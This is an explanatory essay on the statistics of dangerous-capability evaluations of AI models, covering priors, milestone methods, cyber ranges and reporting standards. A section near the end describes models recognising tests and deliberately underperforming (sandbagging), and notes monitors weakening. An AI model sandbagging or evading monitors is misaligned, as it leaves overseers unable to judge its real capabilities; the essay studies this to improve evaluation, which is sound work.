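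Kaur bases the factor an evaluator should demand on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the evidence must favour the safer hypothesis by a factor of 100. Reaching that factor takes 915 clean trials when *h* is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Even with 100,000 trials, a clean record can't favour the safer hypothesis by a factor of two once *h* is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that evaluators of very rare harms need other kinds of evidence, since no test set of feasible size would be large enough.

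Kaur then compared eight existing test suites with these requirements. The chance of detecting a halving of the harm rate from 1% ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. Bounding one model's rate takes fewer prompts, and seven of the eight suites had the 299 needed to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5% when the true rate is 1%. The audit is informative only about the suites' size, since Kaur assumed the harm rates and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, for example, mainly checks whether models refuse safe requests.

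The paper finds that a clean record, with no harmful answers, can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean record provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single harmful answer provides 2.8, both in favour of the safer model. Even one harmful answer favours the safer model because the more dangerous model would be expected to give about five, and the safer one two or three. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer is evidence of danger only at lower rates, below about 0.27% in this case.

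The calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Agent runs that share a fault are not, and neither are rewordings of one prompt. Suppose the success rate averages 25.9% but varies between set-ups, so that two runs in the same set-up have a correlation of 0.1. A model would then fail all ten runs in a set-up 13% of the time, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. If a broken tool made every run fail, ten runs would be no more informative than one, which gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the success rate.

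Kaur's framework also applies to skilled attackers, but a whole campaign counts as one trial because they adapt each prompt to the model's earlier answers. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign favours the acceptable hypothesis by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of both, a failure favours neither hypothesis. These percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Without it, a reader can't tell whether ten failures occurred because the model lacks the capability or because the test would have missed it.

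### Learning from partial progress

A failed attempt may have stopped at the first step or just before the last. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) takes into account how far failed attempts got. Its milestone method divides a task into ordered stages, starts the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, and multiplies the estimated success rates.

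Running each stage separately tests all of them, even if the model rarely passes the first. If a task has two stages and the model passes each 5% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 400 attempts. In 100 full attempts, it would reach the second stage only about five times. Running each stage 100 times takes roughly as much work as 100 full attempts, since each stage is only part of the task, but it reduces the variance of the estimated success rate for the whole task by a factor of more than nine.

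The method can give a very low estimate from a small number of failures. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at every stage. With a uniform prior for each stage, the predictive probability of completing the task is (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper credible limit below 1 in 2,700. Ten failures at the whole task would have given a predictive probability of 1 in 12.

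Most of that difference comes from assuming that success at one stage doesn't make success at another more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden factor determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If such a factor determined success at all four stages of a task, and each stage had a success rate of 1 in 12, the model would complete the whole task 1 time in 12 rather than 1 time in 21,000.

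They also calculate how many attempts an attacker could make while the chance of ever completing "Implement paper" stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Each try at a stage counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the forty recorded failures support this claim for up to 185 attempts. If the model keeps the stages it has already passed, they support it for only 10. An attacker who can save progress is therefore much more dangerous than one who has the same success rates but can't. Both figures assume that nothing earlier in the campaign raises the model's chance of passing a stage above what it was from the evaluator's prepared state.

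*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) checked the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, running each stage and each full task 100 times. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old, but the study was testing the method. When a full run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the estimates generally matched the observed success rates. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and in seven of the ten tasks the observed rate was above the estimate's 97.5% upper limit. On a task of following clues through a series of folders, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the model got the right final answer 79% of the time.

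The bias arises because models find routes that the evaluator didn't plan for. They complete stages in a different order, skip them or guess an intermediate result. A real attacker would care only about the outcome, so the relevant figures are those based on the final answer. When a model has no successes on a task, a low milestone estimate is therefore evidence that it is unlikely to succeed by the planned route, but much weaker evidence that it is unlikely to succeed by any route.

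Phuong and colleagues used a second method for stages that the model never passes. Each time the model acts, it proposes several possible next steps, and an expert picks the first one that should make progress. If the expert picks option *i*, the estimated probability of success is multiplied by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Picking the first option halves the estimate, even when the model would have got the step right without help, so ten such steps reduce it to less than 1 in 1,000.

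Højmark and colleagues found that this expert-assisted method underestimated success on every task, and by more than the milestone method did. In one simple task, the model had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it, which it did successfully 96% of the time, but the expert-assisted estimate was 0.4%. The amount of help a model needs may still be useful for comparing models on the same task. But a developer who treats the estimate as a probability of success could be falsely reassured about a model that almost always succeeds.

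Counting completed steps, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) does on its cyber ranges, is cruder but isn't presented as a probability. Where a model gets stuck can also change how a zero should be interpreted. When the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint completed the range a month later.

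### When zero may mean zero

An obvious objection to these small positive probabilities is that the model may be unable to do the task, a possibility to which any beta prior assigns zero probability. If the task is impossible for the model, the uniform-prior forecasts made before each of the first hundred attempts add up to 4.2 expected successes, even though every attempt will fail.

The objection is right about the prior, and an evaluator can answer it by giving some probability to a success rate of exactly zero, as Jeffreys did. But failures alone are weak evidence that the rate is exactly zero, whereas a single genuine success would prove that the model can do the task. Ten failures are 35 times as probable if the task is impossible for the model as they are if its success rate is 30%, but only 2.9 times as probable as at a rate of 10%, and 1.1 times as probable as at 1%. An evaluator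 who becomes confident after ten failures that the model can't do the task must already have thought that low but positive rates were unlikely.

Knowing how a model works gives better evidence that its true success rate is zero. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text-only language model. Its architecture and training data show that it can't process audio, so no trials are needed. A similar argument is hard to make about hacking, because current models can already carry out many of the individual steps.

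A test's design can also make success impossible. If a model needs at least 150 million tokens to finish a range and the evaluator stops each run at 100 million, its success rate in that test is exactly zero. The uniform prior then gives the wrong forecast for another run of the test. But it would be a more serious mistake to conclude that the model can't finish the range, because an attacker with a larger budget would not face the same limit.

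This dispute affects only the forecast, because the exact upper bound and the threshold test are valid whether the true rate is zero or positive. Evidence about how the model failed can help decide how much probability to give to a true rate of zero. AISI, in its template for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous capability, considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities but advises less confidence as results approach the danger threshold. A model that fails ten times at the first step of "The Last Ones" and one that fails ten times after an average of 16 steps both have zero successes, but inability is a much less plausible explanation for the second model's failures.

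## What should a report print beside the number?

An evaluator should print the counts, an interval and the predictive probability under two named priors. Someone deciding whether to add safeguards needs the probability, and a reviewer needs the counts to recalculate it with their own prior. None of these figures shows whether the test measured the right thing, so the evaluator also has to describe how the trials were run.

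### One probability or an interval?

A decision-maker can use a predictive probability to judge whether safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose a successful attack would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are then worth having if the attack has more than a 1% chance of success. After ten failures in ten trials, the predictive probability is 8.3% with a uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior, so the developer should add them either way. With the observed pass rate of 0%, the expected loss is zero however much an attack would cost. With the 95% confidence interval of 0% to 31%, the expected loss is between zero and 31 times the cost of the safeguards, so the interval doesn't determine whether to add them.

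The predictive probability is also enough for repeated attempts if every success does equal damage, because the expected number of successes in *k* attempts is *k* times that probability. If the first success does all the damage, the developer instead needs the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts.

Printing the counts is useful because readers can't recover them from the predictive probability. With a uniform prior, 0 successes in 10 trials, 1 in 22 and 2 in 34 all give exactly 1/12, or about 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior gives 4.5%, 6.5% and 7.1% respectively, so a reader who prefers it needs the counts to know which figure applies. The counts also affect the estimated risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 90.1% for the first record, 96.6% for the second and 98.4% for the third.

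Counts also let readers apply their own knowledge of the task. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer. Someone who shared that view might have used a Beta(1, 9) prior, which gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 10% chance of success. After 12 successes in 12 trials, that prior gives 13/22, or 59%, for the next attempt. This seems too low for a model that has never failed, so the prior probably put too much weight on failure. A reader who had only the headline probability couldn't run this check.

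An interval shows roughly how much evidence there is, but it's a poor way to compare models by eye. *Don't Pass@k* recommends posterior estimates with credible intervals, and treats a gap between models as meaningful when their intervals don't overlap. With ten trials, this rule is very strict. Under uniform priors, the 95% credible interval is 11% to 61% for a model with 3 successes in 10 and 59% to 98% for a model with 9 in 10. The intervals overlap, yet the probability that the second model has the higher success rate is 99.6%.

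### Two model entries

The table gives an entry for GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy and one for Claude Opus 4.6's record of only failures on "The Last Ones" at AISI's larger token budget.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Successes / trials | 12 / 12 | 0 / 10 |
| Event predicted | One further attempt succeeds under the same conditions | One further attempt succeeds under the same conditions |
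| Probability, uniform prior | 92.9% | 8.3% |
| Probability, Jeffreys prior | 96.2% | 4.5% |
| 95% confidence interval for the success rate (Clopper–Pearson) | 74% to 100% | 0% to 31% |
| Stopping rule | Twelve attempts, fixed in advance | Ten attempts, fixed in advance |
| Lost or excluded runs | None reported | None reported |
| Main conditions | Pre-release version, cyber safeguards off, more initial access than intended | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
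| Partial progress | Not needed | Average of 16 of 32 steps |

The stopping rules in the table are assumptions. AISI started twelve attempts with each of the two Astra models and gave three models ten long attempts each at "The Last Ones", which suggests that it fixed the number of attempts beforehand. In a real entry, the evaluator would state the rule it used.

The row for the predicted event matters most when someone quotes the probability alone. "An 8.3% chance of success" could refer to one attempt, a week of attempts or an attack on a real company. If the main concern is an attacker who can retry, the evaluator should also report the chance of at least one success in several attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, that chance over ten further attempts is 48% with the uniform prior and 29% with the Jeffreys prior.

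### Choosing the prior or the stopping point afterwards

An evaluator who picks the prior after seeing the results can lower the reported probability. The Jeffreys prior gives a lower probability than the uniform prior when fewer than half the trials succeed, and a higher one when more than half do. Suppose a developer runs ten trials and always reports the lower of the two probabilities. If all true success rates are equally common, this lowers the reported probability by an average of only about one percentage point compared with always using the uniform prior. But after ten failures it lowers it by 3.8 points, nearly half the original figure. Printing both probabilities every time prevents the developer from reporting only the lower one.

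The effect of the stopping rule depends on which number the evaluator reports. Suppose an evaluator stops testing a model at its first success. If the true success rate is 30%, the observed pass rate will average 52% over many such evaluations, because a model that succeeds on the first try gets a reported rate of 100%, with no later trials that could lower it.

A predictive probability based on a fixed prior doesn't need correction for the evaluator's stopping rule. Suppose a model with true success rate *p* succeeds three times in ten trials. If the evaluator planned ten trials, the probability of that result is C(10, 3) × *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third success, and it came on the tenth trial, the probability is C(9, 2) × *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷. The two expressions differ only by a constant factor, which drops out of Bayes' rule, so a uniform prior gives a 33.3% chance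 of success on the next trial in both cases. If true success rates follow the prior, a third of models with that record will succeed on the next trial under either stopping rule.

The forecast can still be biased for a given model. If testing stops at the first success, the uniform-prior forecast for a model with a true success rate of 30% averages 45%.

The other figures in the entry do depend on the stopping rule. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 65% if the evaluator planned ten trials and 60% if they planned to stop at the third success. Jeffreys' rule also gives a different prior under the second plan, which lowers the predictive probability from 31.8% to 28.6%. An evaluator who writes "Jeffreys prior" without giving the stopping rule therefore hasn't fully specified the calculation.

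Discarding results does far more damage than stopping early, and no prior corrects for it. Suppose a developer runs ten trials, sees a success, adjusts something trivial and starts again, for up to five batches. If the true rate is 20% throughout, there is a 43% chance that at least one batch will contain no successes. A developer who reports only that batch can print "0 of 10" and a predictive probability of 8.3%. Reporting every trial, including those run before the final set-up, prevents this.

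Evaluators often have a good reason to adjust the set-up, since a badly worded prompt can hide what a model can do. But if they report the pass rate from whichever set-up scored best, that rate will tend to be too high. If an evaluator tries five prompts for ten trials each, and the model's true rate is 30% with all of them, the best of the five pass rates will average 47%. A pass rate from fresh trials with the chosen prompt would not have this bias.

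Lost runs are easier to handle, because the evaluator can calculate the chance of success with all of them counted as failures and again with all of them counted as successes. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed attempts and lost a twelfth to an infrastructure fault. With a uniform prior, the chance of success on the next attempt is 92.3% without the lost run, 85.7% if it counts as a failure and 92.9% if it counts as a success. If four of the twelve runs had crashed and the other eight had succeeded, the chance would be 90% without the lost runs and 64% if all four counted as failures. Readers can do these calculations themselves if the report prints the number of runs started as well as the number completed.

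### What the reporting standards require

The most detailed of the standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, then set out 28 criteria for judging how well a developer reports such an evaluation. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum. The score covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a flawed test.

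To meet the minimum standard set by McCaslin and colleagues, a report must give a suitable measure of statistical uncertainty for its results, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs behind the statistics. In an invented example of good reporting, a model scores 47.3% over ten runs of a whole benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. They also expect the maximum score to be informative in most cases, since one dangerous answer can matter more than the average. For pass-or-fail trials, the maximum shows only whether the model ever succeeded, which readers can already see from the number of passes.

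These requirements cover only part of the model entries above. STREAM leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, so the textbook standard error would meet the minimum even though it is zero for both records. The checklist doesn't include a prior, a stopping rule or a count of lost runs, and an evaluator could give the number of runs "included for the statistics reported" without mentioning any others.

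For full credit under STREAM, the developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after the test. In another of the invented examples, the evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. That rule refers to the score, not the interval. The distinction wouldn't matter for a score of 47.3% with an upper limit of 52.5%, since both are below 60%, but it can decide the verdict when there are only ten trials. If all ten fail, the score of 0% is below a 5% threshold, but the interval extends to 31%. An evaluator who sets a threshold in advance should therefore also say whether the score or the interval's upper limit has to fall below it.

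Evaluators also often don't say what their average is meant to estimate. The US standards agency, NIST, addresses this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, its February 2026 summary of a longer report. Like Milletarì and Kundu, NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from performance on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). NIST calculated both for 22 language models. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

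NIST also recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The AI models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, their success varied more between questions but less between repeated answers to the same question. Forecasts for repeated attempts would therefore have to differ between the two sets.

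NIST advises evaluators to define the accuracy they are measuring, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but it doesn't prescribe one formula. Naming the prior fits this advice because the prior is one of the assumptions behind a predictive probability.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader conditions. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, and externally valid if it holds in real conditions. A predictive probability does little to show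 either, since it assumes that the next attempt will take place under the same conditions as the trials.

The guide does not cover how to interpret results. Its most relevant advice is that evaluators who refine a test between runs should record what they changed, why, and how the changes affected the results. Readers could use that record to spot the repeated batches and the best-of-five prompt in the examples above.

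### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging over *p* accounts for uncertainty about the success rate in the test, but not for differences between the test and the situation a reader cares about. Running more trials doesn't account for those differences either.

AISI published a long list of such differences for Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the most direct one, a misconfigured router. The models started on a machine outside the protected network and were supposed to break into its outward-facing computers first. The fault let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and go straight to the protected services. The 92.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore a forecast for a somewhat easier task than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, so the shortcut didn't make the task trivial, but nobody can tell from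 the twelve successes how much it helped. A few trials with the router repaired would be better evidence about the intended task than a thousand more with the fault.

A fault in an evaluation can also make success impossible. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that no model could solve it. Ten failures on it would have given no information about a model's ability, but the result would still have been recorded as 0 of 10, as it would for a working test. An evaluator can guard against this by checking that a person, or a model known to have the capability, can complete the task.

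The number also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy. STREAM requires evaluators to list their elicitation methods and, for full credit, their limits on time or tokens. These details matter most for a record of failures, since an attacker may have a larger budget.

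Disabling safeguards shifts the number in the opposite direction. The AI Security Institute tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Only a test of whole attacks with the safeguards on would give an attacker's success rate with the public model. Multiplying the remaining 8.5% by the success rate on Zero Energy would not give that rate. The result could be too low because an attacker can reword a refused request, and ten independent tries at 8.5% each would give a 59% chance of at least one answer. It could also be too high, because a long attack needs many answers and account monitoring could end it partway through.

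### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the model tries as hard in the test as outside it. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien reports that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of the test, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide an ability to hack.

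Even a small suspicion of sandbagging can largely determine the forecast. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model would fail every trial on purpose, and a uniform prior for its true ability in either case. Ten failures in ten trials are certain if the model is sandbagging and have a probability of 1/11 if it isn't, so the probability of sandbagging rises to 55%. The failures give no information about a sandbagging model's true ability, so its chance of success when it tries is still 50%. For a model that isn't sandbagging, the chance is 8.3%. The overall probability of success on a real attempt is therefore 31%.

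More trials make this worse. After a hundred failures, the probability of sandbagging is 92%, and the forecast for a real attempt rises to 46%. These figures exaggerate the problem for a very hard task, because the uniform prior makes a hundred honest failures seem more surprising than they should be. But they show why an evaluator who suspects sandbagging should look for other evidence, such as signs in the transcripts that the model gave up on purpose, rather than just repeat the test. Such signs may be getting harder to find. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening.

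### A precise answer to the wrong question

A narrow posterior can be far from the rate that matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Suppose this score came from 1,000 independent trials. With a uniform prior, the predictive probability would be 99.9% and the 95% credible interval would run from 99.6% to almost 100%. But the model scored only 39.0% on a version of the test that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. An interval that was correct for the original test would be about 60 percentage points too high for these newer vulnerabilities.

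NIST's generalized accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, because it treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from the population of interest. Older vulnerabilities aren't a random sample of future ones. Models may have seen the older ones in training, and people may find the easiest flaws first.

The gap between a cyber range and a defended company is harder to measure. By Zorz's account, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. That could matter, since the models' goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. But a real company could be easier to attack in other ways, because the range had no outdated systems and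 no employees to deceive. So a reader can't be sure whether 92.9% is too high or too low for a real network, though the lack of defenders is a strong reason to think it's too high for a well-guarded one. Irregular measured a 100% success rate for GPT-6 Astra in its network attack simulations, but found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

In biology, the test can be even further from the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people could complete the work itself, though it used models from mid-2025 and may have been too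 small to detect a modest benefit. Still, collecting a thousand more written protocols would have given a more precise estimate of how well people write protocols without reducing the uncertainty about their success rate in the laboratory.
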